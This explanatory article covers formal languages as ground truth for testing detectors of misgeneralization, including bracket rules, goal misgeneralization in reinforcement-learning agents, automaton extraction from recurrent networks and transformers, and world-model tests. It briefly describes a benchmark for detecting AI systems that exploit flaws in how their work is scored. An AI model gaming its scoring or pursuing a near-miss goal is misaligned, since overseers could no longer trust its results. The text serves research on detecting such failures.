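# Formal-language tasks as ground truth for testing methods that detect misgeneralization

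## Intended rules, near-miss rules and what it means to detect the difference

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule for membership. Researchers train small neural networks to sort members from non-members. The networks often score perfectly on test strings yet follow a slightly different rule from the intended one, and the difference shows only on kinds of strings that were absent from training. This is a form of misgeneralization, in which a trained system behaves competently on new inputs but follows the wrong rule. Misgeneralization is hard to study in most AI systems because nobody can write out the right answer for every possible input. In a formal language, the membership rule gives the right answer for every string, so researchers can deliberately leave the training data ambiguous, find out which rule each network learned, and count how often a detection method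 identifies that rule correctly.

### Strings, automata and brackets

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of those symbols. A recognizer is a device that reads a string and accepts or rejects it, and the strings it accepts make up the language it recognizes. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* that experiments on what networks can compute should use this accept-or-reject format, because the theory that classifies languages by difficulty is a theory of recognizers.

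A finite automaton is the simplest recognizer that matters here. It has a fixed number of states, of which one is the starting state and some are accepting. It reads a string symbol by symbol, moving from one state to the next according to each symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) uses the example of PARITY, the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. An automaton for PARITY needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. On `1011` the automaton passes through odd, odd, even and odd, and rejects.

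Recognizing balanced brackets takes more than a finite automaton. The language of balanced brackets is called the Dyck language, or Dyck-1 when there is only one type of bracket. Dyck-1 includes `(())` and `()()` but not `(()`. One can check a string by keeping a running count that goes up by one at each `(` and down by one at each `)`. The string is balanced if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. Since brackets can nest to any depth, the count has no upper limit, and a machine with finitely many states cannot store it. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) lists Dyck-1 among the counter languages, which require a finite automaton plus a counter that can grow without bound.

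A cap on length changes this. A balanced string of at most 40 symbols is never more than 20 deep, so an automaton with 22 states (one for each depth from 0 to 20, and one for "already wrong") can handle all of them. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) insist on strings of unbounded length because a maximum length makes every language finite and removes many of the differences between classes of language. This also matters in practice, because every training set has a longest string.

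A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time, much as an automaton does, and at each step computes a new list of numbers (its hidden state) from the old list and the new symbol. A transformer, the design behind large language models, gives every position in the string its own list of numbers and, at each layer, mixes into each list a weighted sum of the others. Components called attention heads set the weights. In Butoi and colleagues' set-up, both kinds of network turn the last list of numbers into a probability and accept the string if that probability is at least one half. Neither procedure requires the network to store a running count or anything else in the experimenter's rule.

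### Two rules that fit the same strings

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a bracket task in which two rules fit the training data equally well. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The Equal-Count rule requires only that o(n) = c(n). The Nested rule also requires that o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point in the string. Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and the other half satisfy neither. If the experimenter wants the network to learn Nested, then Nested is the intended rule and Equal-Count is a near-miss rule.

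| String | Running count | Equal-Count | Nested | Can appear in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()` | 1, 0 | accept | accept | yes |
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | yes |
| `((` | 1, 2 | reject | reject | yes |
| `())` | 1, 0, −1 | reject | reject | yes |
| `)(` | −1, 0 | accept | reject | no |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject | no |

A network that has learned either rule gets the first four strings right, and would also get a million more of the same sort right. The two rules disagree on the string `)(`. Equal-Count accepts it because its count ends at zero, but Nested rejects it because the count falls to −1 after the first character. A distinguishing input is one on which the intended rule and some other rule disagree, and `)(` is the shortest one for this pair. Equal-Count is a near-miss rule, meaning that it agrees with the intended rule on all or almost all of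 the training data but differs elsewhere.

Distinguishing inputs are not exotic. Of the sixteen bracket strings of length four, six have equal counts and only two of those nest properly, which leaves four. At length 20 they number 167,960 out of 1,048,576, or 16%. A training set of uniformly random strings would be full of them, and the ambiguity exists only because Li and colleagues kept them out. It could also arise by accident. Random non-members are often too easy to reject, so Butoi and colleagues make half of their candidate negatives by taking a member of the language and making a few random edits, usually very few. Apply this to brackets and a single insertion, deletion or replacement can never turn a balanced string into a distinguishing one, because it always upsets the totals. A data set whose negatives were all one edit away from a balanced string would look demanding and would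 still leave counting and nesting tied. (The other half of Butoi and colleagues' candidates are uniformly random strings, which would break the tie.)

Any finite dataset is consistent with infinitely many rules, so ruling out one near-miss rule still leaves others. For example, "properly nested and at most 20 deep" agrees with Nested on every string of up to 40 symbols, and so does the same rule with any larger number in place of 20.

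Philosophers know this problem from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, whose argument is explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). If someone has never added numbers of 57 or more, their past use of "plus" fits addition, but it also fits "quus", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Their past use does not settle whether 68 plus 57 should be 125 or 5. Kripke's sceptic goes on to deny that any fact settles it, but a bracket experiment does not need to go that far, because the experimenter has stipulated the intended rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the problem to language models and argues that success on a finite test set, even one unlike the training data, does not establish that a model has acquired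 the rule.

### Losing competence and following the wrong rule

The term "goal misgeneralization" comes from work on agents that learn by reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, dodges obstacles and collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It was using its skill to go right rather than to get the coin.

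Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use one agent to show the difference between goal misgeneralization and a loss of capability. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, in a world that often contained an expert bot it could follow. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization, which Shah and colleagues define by two conditions: in the new setting, the system still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. The system need not represent a goal internally or "desire" anything. Goal misgeneralization can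 occur because two settings of a network's parameters can do equally well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which of them training reaches depends on the biases of the method and on chance, including the random starting values.

The distinction also applies to brackets, though whether a classifier's rule can stand for a goal is a separate question. A network that answers haphazardly on strings like `())(` is no longer competent on them, whereas one that accepts them all and still rejects every string with unequal totals is competently applying Equal-Count. Langosco and colleagues warn that the two failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples without a reward. Formal languages make this easier because the experimenter can write down the rival rules and check whether the network's answers match one of them almost everywhere.

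Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this ambiguity precisely in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives, U and Ũ, if the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution available for training. Their lemma concerns training methods that may return any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. If Ũ differs sharply from U on some other distribution, such a method may return an agent that competently pursues Ũ there. This is because an agent that switches to Ũ outside training is still optimal in training, so the method may return it. For brackets, let U give one point for each answer that is right by Nested, and Ũ one point for each that is right by Equal-Count. Li and colleagues' training data are ambiguous between the two.

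How worrying this is depends on how likely it is. The lemma assumes a training method that favours none of the agents that do equally well, but real methods do favour some. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studies the same pair of bracket rules using a theory in which, among solutions that fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower "local learning coefficient", a measure of how tightly a solution pins down the network's parameters. This effect grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. The paper acknowledges that it is a hypothesis, not a theorem, that ordinary training behaves like Bayesian learning. If the hypothesis is roughly right, the training data don't determine which rule the network learns, but the training procedure favours one in a partly predictable way.

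A model can learn the wrong rule even when some training cases distinguish it from the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training that contains a small share α of distinguishing situations and stops within some tolerance ε of the best possible score. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, a policy that wholly pursues the wrong goal can still pass as good enough. For example, if one training string in a thousand is distinguishing and the experimenter accepts 99.9% accuracy, a model that only counts brackets qualifies. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to go for the coin.

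### What counts as a detector, and how to score one

A detector is any procedure that examines a trained network and returns a verdict or a graded score on whether the network follows the intended rule. Detectors with only black-box access feed in strings and look at the network's answers. Detectors with internal access can also read the network's activations and attention weights, or disable part of the network and see what changes.

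Whether the detector may use distinguishing inputs matters more. If it may, the bracket case is nearly trivial, since a few hundred strings like `)(` will expose a network that only counts. Without them, a counting network and a nesting network that are both perfect on everything else give the same answer to every string the detector can try, so no analysis of those answers can beat guessing. Any remaining evidence has to be in the network's confidence or its internal workings. Li and colleagues took on this harder task, reading attention patterns only on ordinary strings and using them to predict what each network does on the held-out ones. This version is also more realistic, because someone who already knows which inputs to try hardly needs a detector. A detector that has to search for distinguishing inputs by itself is an intermediate case, and how much searching it needs is part of the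 result.

Precision and recall are the usual measures for a yes-or-no verdict. Precision is the share of flagged networks that follow a wrong rule, and recall is the share of networks following a wrong rule that the detector flags. Suppose 20 of 100 networks are counters, and a detector flags 25 networks, including 15 of the counters. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75%, and it raises false alarms on 10 of the 80 good networks. Precision depends heavily on how common the fault is. If only 2 of the 100 networks were counters, a detector with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms would have a precision of about 11%.

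The usual measure for a graded score is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the detector tends to rank good cases above bad ones. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easier to compare but can mislead anyone who needs a threshold to use one. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI systems that exploit flaws in how their work is scored, tested six language models as detectors. One of them, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 0.817 but raised a false alarm on 35% of harmless cases at the benchmark's common threshold, because its suspicion scores were generally high. The benchmark also reports AUROC separately for each source of data, since a detector can raise its pooled AUROC by separating the easy bad cases of one source from the easy good cases of another.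 A bracket experiment could have the same problem. If all its shallow networks counted brackets and all its deep ones checked nesting, a detector that measured only network depth would get a perfect score.

A detector of misgeneralization also has to be scored on how well it predicts what the network does with distinguishing inputs, because it can reliably find an internal structure that has no bearing on that behaviour. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a similar failure with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Across three language models, the probes achieved an AUROC above 0.98 at detecting whether the experimenters had injected an error, while the best signal from the models' outward behaviour reached only 0.57 to 0.62. The same probes scored between 0.49 and 0.53, about chance, at predicting whether the error would spoil the model's final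 answer.

### Knowing one rule and inferring the other

The experimenter wrote the intended rule and so knows it exactly, but has to infer the learned rule from what the network does. The "true" label used to score a detector is therefore also an inference. Li and colleagues base theirs on how the network classifies 1,000 strings that have equal totals but do not nest. They label a network Nested if it rejects nearly all of these strings and Equal-Count if it accepts nearly all of them.

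That is good evidence, but it has two weaknesses. All 1,000 strings have the same correct answer, so a network that rejected anything unfamiliar would get a perfect score without checking nesting. Also, zero mistakes on 1,000 random strings puts the error rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, only for strings drawn in the same way. Langosco and colleagues met a related problem in CoinRun, where "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" both fitted the agent's behaviour, and they needed further experiments to favour the first.

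Proof can settle whether a model follows the intended rule only in some cases. For finite automata, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* says that an input of r − 1 symbols is enough to tell apart any two states of a machine known to have r distinct states, but that no algorithm can identify every machine when the number of states is unknown. For networks, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that no general algorithm can decide whether a recurrent language model, even one with a single hidden layer, matches a given probabilistic finite automaton. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) derives the same result from the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will stop, and which no program can solve in every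 case. These theorems cover the worst case and unlimited string lengths, and Strobl and colleagues note that assuming exact arithmetic has made recurrent networks look more powerful in theory than they are in practice. A particular small network may well be checkable. Li and colleagues' classifiers take at most 40 brackets, so a finite table of about 2.2 trillion entries would fully describe each one's behaviour. Filling in that table at a million strings a second would take 25 days for each of the 270 networks they trained.

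## Recurrent networks with perfect test scores, checked by extracting an automaton

If a network's behaviour is simple enough, an automaton with a few states describes it as fully as a table with trillions of entries, and one can compare that automaton with the intended rule. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a way to obtain such automata from trained recurrent networks without trying every string. They applied it to networks that had made no mistakes in training and almost none on held-out strings, and several of these networks had not learned the intended rule.

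### Learning an automaton from queries

The method builds on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown language from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query. A membership query is a string, and the teacher answers whether it belongs to the language. An equivalence query is an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it recognizes exactly the unknown language or returns a counterexample, which is a string the automaton classifies incorrectly.

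L* records the answers in a table, with a row for each beginning of a string (a prefix) and a column for each ending (a suffix). An entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix belongs to the language, and 0 if not. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states, since some ending leads to acceptance after one and rejection after the other. If their rows match, L* gives them the same state until a new column separates them. (The compression and distinction tests for models of routes and games rest on the same principle.)

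Suppose the teacher knows the Nested rule for brackets. L* starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The empty string is balanced, so the entry is 1. L* then extends the prefix by one symbol. Both `(` and `)` get a 0, which no row has yet, so `(` becomes a second state. Its own extensions, `((` and `()`, get 0 and 1 and so match existing rows. Every state now has a destination for every symbol, and L* submits its first automaton. In this automaton, either bracket leads from the accepting state to the rejecting one, and a `)` leads back. It therefore accepts `))`, which the teacher returns as a counterexample. L* responds by adding a column for the suffix `)`:

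| Prefix | followed by nothing | followed by `)` | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | balanced so far |
| `(` | 0 | 1 | one bracket open |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | dead end |
| `((` | 0 | 0 | dead end |
| `()` | 1 | 0 | balanced so far |
| `)(` | 0 | 0 | dead end |
| `))` | 0 | 0 | dead end |

The row for `)` is new, so L* makes it a third state and fills in the rows for its extensions, `)(` and `))`. The prefix `((` has the same row as `)`, so L* assigns both to the same state, and its second automaton recognizes only brackets nested one deep. The counterexample `(())` would then lead L* to an automaton that handles depth two, and so on.

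If the teacher were a network that only counts brackets, one entry in the table, for `)(` followed by nothing, would change to 1. L* has to query that string to complete its table, so it finds the shortest distinguishing input after about a dozen queries, with no hint about where to look. Anyone would find `)(` by chance with only two symbols, but finding the right string that way is much harder with an alphabet of 30 or 40.

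If a finite automaton can recognize the language and the teacher always answers correctly, L* ends with the smallest automaton that recognizes it. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of Angluin's algorithm. So when extraction from a network goes wrong, the cause is an incorrect answer from the teacher.

### A network as the teacher

Membership queries are easy to answer for a trained network, by running the string through it and checking whether the network accepts it. But no algorithm can answer equivalence queries for every recurrent network, and *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes such queries as almost always infeasible for practical systems in general.

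The usual substitute is random testing. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use a standard formula for the number of tests. At the i-th equivalence query they draw

n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random cases. This keeps the chance of ever approving an automaton that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases below δ. With both set to 0.5%, the first query takes about 1,200 cases and each later one about 140 more. As with any random sample, the guarantee covers only cases drawn in the same way.

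Weiss and colleagues use the network's hidden states to direct the search instead. They divide the space of possible hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. The comparison goes as follows:

1. Begin with a single region that contains every hidden state.
2. Feed the same symbols to the network and to the automaton that L* has proposed, working outwards from the empty string, and note which automaton state goes with each region.
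3. If the network and the automaton give different verdicts on a string along the way, return that string to L* as a counterexample.
4. If one region ends up paired with two automaton states, take the strings that led there and add an ending on which the two automaton states disagree. Run the longer strings through the network. If the network contradicts the automaton on any of them, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the network itself tells the two cases apart, which means that the region was too coarse. Split it in two and start again.
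5. If the comparison finishes without a conflict, accept the automaton.

A single region is so coarse that the procedure could stop far too early. Weiss and colleagues therefore supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start, and make the first split much finer than later ones by cutting along ten dimensions at once.

Every counterexample is a real disagreement between the network and the automaton, because the procedure returns a string only after checking that the two classify it differently. Often the network is right and the automaton is still too simple, and the intended rule is needed to tell which one is wrong. Finding no counterexample is much weaker evidence that the two agree, because the comparison follows only one hidden state from each region, and another hidden state in the same region may behave differently a few symbols later. In one of Weiss and colleagues' own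 runs, the procedure accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a language that needs five states, and the automaton matched the network poorly.

### Errors behind perfect scores

The Tomita grammars are seven small languages over 0 and 1, named after Masaru Tomita, that researchers commonly use to test automaton extraction. One contains the strings without `000`, and another contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Each can be recognized by an automaton with at most five states. Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each language and recovered the correct automaton from all seven networks, in under two seconds each. The network for the sixth grammar scored 99.94% on held-out strings, so it got a few wrong, but the procedure missed these errors and accepted the correct automaton as equivalent to the network.

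They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata with five or ten states. Extraction, limited to 30 seconds per network, confirmed exactly the intended language in 36 of them.

The four networks below were trained on richer languages. Each classified its whole training set correctly but accepted strings that it should have rejected.

| Intended language | Training strings | Score on other strings | A wrongly accepted string | Search time for it |
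|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets with letters in between | about 44,600 | at least 99.9% | a deeply nested, unbalanced string | 10.7 s |
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 100% of 2,000 | `25.net` | 1.6 s |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | 20,000 | 100% of 2,000 | `aca11` | 85.4 s |
| Lists in the JSON data format, without nesting | 20,000 | 100% of 2,000 | `[[,]` | 7.1 s |

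The bracket network was a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, and its training strings included nesting up to 11 deep. As in the worked example, L* produced automata that handled deeper and deeper nesting, and for a while every counterexample was a balanced string nested too deeply for the automaton to accept. After about 42 seconds of searching in total, the procedure returned an unbalanced string that the network accepts. The next automaton was similar, but not identical, to one that handles nesting correctly up to some depth. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the network had fitted random peculiarities of its training data.

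In the email run, L* received seven counterexamples beyond the string supplied at the start. The network had classified four of them correctly. It had misclassified the other three, `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, which are invalid because they contain no @.

For the digit network, L* proposed exactly the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds. A researcher who took that as confirmation and stopped would have wrongly passed the network. The procedure kept comparing and splitting regions for another 85 seconds before it reached `aca11`.

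Random sampling did far worse than the guided search. Weiss and colleagues gave both methods the same starting examples and 400 seconds. On the bracket GRU, the random sampler found two counterexamples and reached only nesting depth two, while the guided search reached depth eight. The sampler never found an unbalanced string that the network accepts. On the email network it found nothing. This is unsurprising because, with an alphabet of 38 symbols, only about one random string in two million ends in `.net`, and the network's mistakes cluster around strings that look like addresses.

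They also tried the older approach of first clustering the hidden states, using k-means with up to 100 clusters, and then building an automaton from the clusters. For the bracket networks, the resulting automata roughly resembled nesting to depth three but also accepted some unbalanced strings. For the email network, the automaton rejected every string. These errors may come entirely from the clustering, so they are not evidence against the network. L*, by contrast, separates two states only if the network has classified the strings leading to them differently after the same ending was added to both.

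The study shows that a network can score perfectly on thousands of test strings and still make simple errors, and that a directed search can find some of these errors in seconds. It does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many mistaken networks the procedure missed. Weiss and colleagues call badly generalizing networks "annoyingly frequent" among those with perfect scores, but they do not count them.

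When the experimenter has the intended rule as an automaton, the search can also use it directly. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) compares each automaton that L* proposes with this specification, without waiting for the extraction to finish. In its experiments, this found misclassified strings faster than random sampling or extracting an automaton before checking it.

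### Extraction that does not finish

When a network generalizes badly, extraction tends to run out of time. The search soon finds several misclassified strings, and L* builds a large automaton to account for them. L* has no tolerance for noise, so if a network misclassifies a few odd strings, the automaton needs extra states to reproduce those errors exactly. Weiss and colleagues stopped the run on the JSON network after 400 seconds, when L* had reached 441 states, although six are enough for the intended language. For the email network, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states after about three minutes, but it did little better than guessing on the training strings.

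Every state reflects a distinction that the network makes, so an automaton with 441 states means that the network's rule is far more complicated than the intended one. An experimenter can learn this from the automaton's size without working out what the rule is.

A timeout by itself is a weaker sign. For several of Weiss and colleagues' networks, extraction ran out of time while still looking for conflicts, although it had already found an automaton of the right size that matched the network almost perfectly. Some languages also need many states. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, trained a network to accept strings whose fifth symbol from the right is a 1. An automaton for this has to remember the last five symbols, which takes 32 states. Their network was 99% accurate, but after ten seconds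 the extracted automaton had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68% of strings. For balanced brackets, extraction can't finish even if the network is perfect, because every nesting depth supplies a new counterexample. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the network gets the counterexamples wrong.

The main gain in Wickramasinghe and colleagues' work is speed. They split a region with a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting hidden states, which takes less computation than the curved boundaries of the 2018 method. They tested 27 languages with a limit of ten seconds each. The extracted automata matched 25 of the 27 LSTM networks and 23 of the 27 GRU networks on every test string. The networks had only 16 hidden units, and the test strings had at most 15 symbols. Some of the matched networks had learned a wrong rule. Half of the strings that the networks for "even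 number of 0s and even number of 1s" accepted did not belong to the language, and the extracted four-state automata reproduced this error.

Other recent methods build the automaton from hidden states recorded while the network processes sample strings, without using queries. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) does this for a network trained on PARITY. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) groups hidden states that lie within a set distance of each other, and halves that distance whenever the resulting automaton contradicts itself. It leaves a transition undefined if no sample string exercised it. This is better than guessing, but the undefined transitions may be the ones that matter for detecting misgeneralization, and a method that queries the network can test them.

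The extracted automaton also depends on how thoroughly one searches for counterexamples, which are strings on which it and the network disagree. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, describe the method that won TAYSIR, a competition in extracting simple models from networks. The method uses only the network's outputs, not its hidden states. One of the competition's networks matched an 18-state automaton with an error rate of 0.0002% on validation strings, low enough that ordinary testing would have accepted the automaton. A stronger search still found many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the network was trained on a language that a finite automaton can recognize but failed to generalize to all strings.

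### Transformers, and training on valid strings only

A transformer has no hidden state that it updates from one symbol to the next, so it is not obvious which part of it corresponds to an automaton's state. In *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) used the vector that a one-layer transformer computes at each position just before its final output step. The 2018 method carried over almost unchanged apart from this substitution and the use of output labels other than accept and reject. They trained three transformers on each of several languages, using 10,000 strings of 32 symbols, and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction.

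Adriaensen and Maene's first experiment repeats a set-up from *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, in which the network is given only valid strings. At each position it predicts which symbols may come next and whether the string may end there. One of the languages consists of repetitions of `01`, which is equivalent to brackets nested at most one deep. The intended automaton has three states: one where the only legal symbol is 0, one where it is 1, and a dead end that the automaton enters at the first illegal symbol and never leaves. The automaton they extracted from all three transformers has only the first two states, and it stays in its current state when it reads an illegal symbol.

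The dead-end state is missing because the training data provide no evidence about what to predict there. No prefix of a valid string reaches that state, so a network could predict anything after an illegal symbol without lowering its score.

The usual score could not reveal this either. It counts a string as accepted only if the network marks every symbol in it as legal, so once the network marks one symbol illegal, its later predictions don't matter. On random strings of about 100 symbols, the transformers scored 100% by this measure. Scored on their individual predictions, they reached an F1 (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.045, while marking every symbol legal would have scored 0.023. The extracted two-state automaton matched the networks' predictions with an F1 of 1.000. Extraction worked here as a detector should, showing that the networks followed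 a near-miss rule and which rule it was.

Whether that rule counts as a fault depends on how one uses the transformers. They recognize the language correctly on these strings if one stops reading at the first illegal symbol, but their predictions after that symbol are nearly useless.

On other languages, the same procedure missed errors that transformers made on long strings. For strings whose length is a multiple of two, or of three, it returned the intended automaton from every transformer, yet these transformers accepted only about 59% of valid strings around 100 symbols long. For PARITY (here with an odd number of 1s), it returned the intended automaton from two of the three transformers and timed out on the third, while their average score on long valid strings was 54%. The automata accurately described how the networks handle short strings, with almost perfect agreement at length 10,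 but agreement declined as the strings grew longer. The search works outwards from the empty string and L* receives the shortest counterexample available, so the procedure can easily miss an error that appears only at length 60.

A second experiment used random strings, valid and invalid, and trained the transformers to name the intended automaton's state at every position. This restored the dead end. For the language of strings made up only of 1s, extraction returned the intended two-state automaton, and the best network had a perfect score even on random strings of 1,000 symbols. A single 0 makes a string invalid for good, but the influence of any one symbol on a one-layer transformer shrinks as the string grows, so Adriaensen and Maene tried a 0 followed only by 1s. From position 54 onwards, the network behaved as if there had been no 0. The random tests missed this error because random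 strings almost never contain so long a run of 1s. The extraction missed it too, and constructing the string required both the automaton and some knowledge of how attention works.

The transformers in the first experiment never saw an invalid string in training. Da Silva and Yovine found in November 2026 that a detector can likewise fail to test a network on invalid strings. Their method extracts grammars that can describe unlimited nesting. It builds on an older algorithm that records any unbalanced string as rejected without running it through the network. When applied this way to a transformer that another researcher had trained on balanced brackets, the older algorithm needed 136 queries and returned the correct grammar, which has two rules.

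Da Silva and Yovine then allowed unbalanced strings to reach the same network. It accepted them in 9,535 of 12,001 probes, or 79%. The extracted grammar still accepted the same balanced strings, because such a grammar cannot express any of the network's errors. As a control, Da Silva and Yovine ran both versions on 15 languages that fit the format, and none of the 24,228 probes produced a false alarm.

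The 79% is not an error rate, because each acceptance leads the algorithm to explore further in the same direction, and different probes can spell the same string. The network may also be a poor classifier, since another model from the same source rejected every non-empty string da Silva and Yovine tried. But the extracted grammar alone would have shown no problem with the network. The full search took about 13,600 queries, a hundred times as many as the first run. A much smaller check would have been enough to reveal the problem. During the first run, they separately tried 78 unbalanced strings, and the network accepted 33 of them.

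## Route and game models compared with the true automaton

An automaton extracted from a network is readable only if it has a handful of states. A model that gives driving directions across a city has to distinguish millions of situations, so its extracted automaton would be too large to read. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore skips extraction. It uses the true automaton to produce test cases and measures how often the model's behaviour contradicts that automaton.

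The route and game models continue a sequence by giving each possible next symbol a probability. In the true automaton, every state except one dead end is accepting, so a sequence is valid as long as each symbol in it is a legal move. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every symbol in it a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01.

### Why next-move accuracy is weak evidence

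Researchers usually test such a model by checking whether its top prediction is a legal move. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the automaton if it predicts exactly the right set of legal next moves after every possible sequence. Getting these sets almost right guarantees very little, as their game of "cumulative Connect-4" shows. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and, say, 1,000 rows until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so the state is just the number of disks in each column.

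A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, regardless of earlier moves, contains no information about the board. Yet any move it makes is legal in 99.3% of all states, because 1,000⁷ of the 1,001⁷ possible combinations of column heights have no full column.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, explains what went wrong. According to the theorem, which is also the principle behind the table in L*, two beginnings of a string lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when every continuation is valid after both or after neither. But the shortest continuation that separates two states may be very long. For example, two Connect-4 boards with at least 500 free places in every column agree on all continuations of up to 500 moves. For one pair of boards in the study, the shortest distinguishing continuation has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of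 29 moves fail to distinguish them.

Vafa and colleagues define the interior of a pair of states as the continuations valid from both. The boundary consists of the continuations valid from the first state but not the second, each cut off at the first symbol that is invalid from the second. A test of only the next move mostly samples the interior.

### The compression and distinction tests

The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The experimenters sample 30 continuations from the model after the first sequence and check whether every symbol in them also clears the threshold after the second. The pair scores 1 if every symbol does and 0 otherwise. Compression precision is the average score across pairs.

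The distinction test measures recall and precision for two sequences that lead to different states. Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Distinction precision is the share of the model's boundary that is valid after the first sequence and invalid after the second.

For example, when brackets can be nested at most three deep, the state is the current depth, which is 1 after `(`, 2 after `((` and 1 again after `()(`. A model might allow `)` whenever a bracket is open, but allow `(` only until three have appeared in total. After each of these sequences, both symbols are legal and the model allows both, so a next-symbol test on them detects no error.

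The compression test detects this error. The prefixes `(` and `()(` lead to the same state, but the pair scores 0 because the model accepts the continuation `((` after the first, which makes three opening brackets in total, and rejects it after the second, which would make four.

For the distinction test, compare `(` with `((`:

| Continuation | Truly valid after `(` | Truly valid after `((` | Model after `(` | Model after `((` |
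|---|---|---|---|---|
| `((` | yes | no | accepts | rejects |
| `()((` | yes | no | rejects | rejects |
| `)(((` | yes | no | rejects | rejects |
| `()(` | yes | yes | accepts | rejects |

The first three rows are the whole true boundary up to length four. The model gets one of them right, so its recall is 1/3. Its own boundary has five members: `((`, `()(`, `)((`, `())(` and `)()(`. Only the first truly separates the two states, so its precision is 1/5.

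Both the compression and distinction tests are necessary, because a model that accepts every sequence treats all sequences alike, so it would pass every compression test but have a distinction recall of 0.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on taxi rides. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, lists the turns by compass direction, and ends with a marker that is legal only at the destination. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Since a state combines the current intersection with the destination, the true automaton has about 21 million states.

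The first training set contains 2.9 million shortest paths, the second 31 million shortest paths with randomly simulated traffic, and the third 91 million random walks.

| Training routes | Top prediction is legal | Probe names current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
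| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

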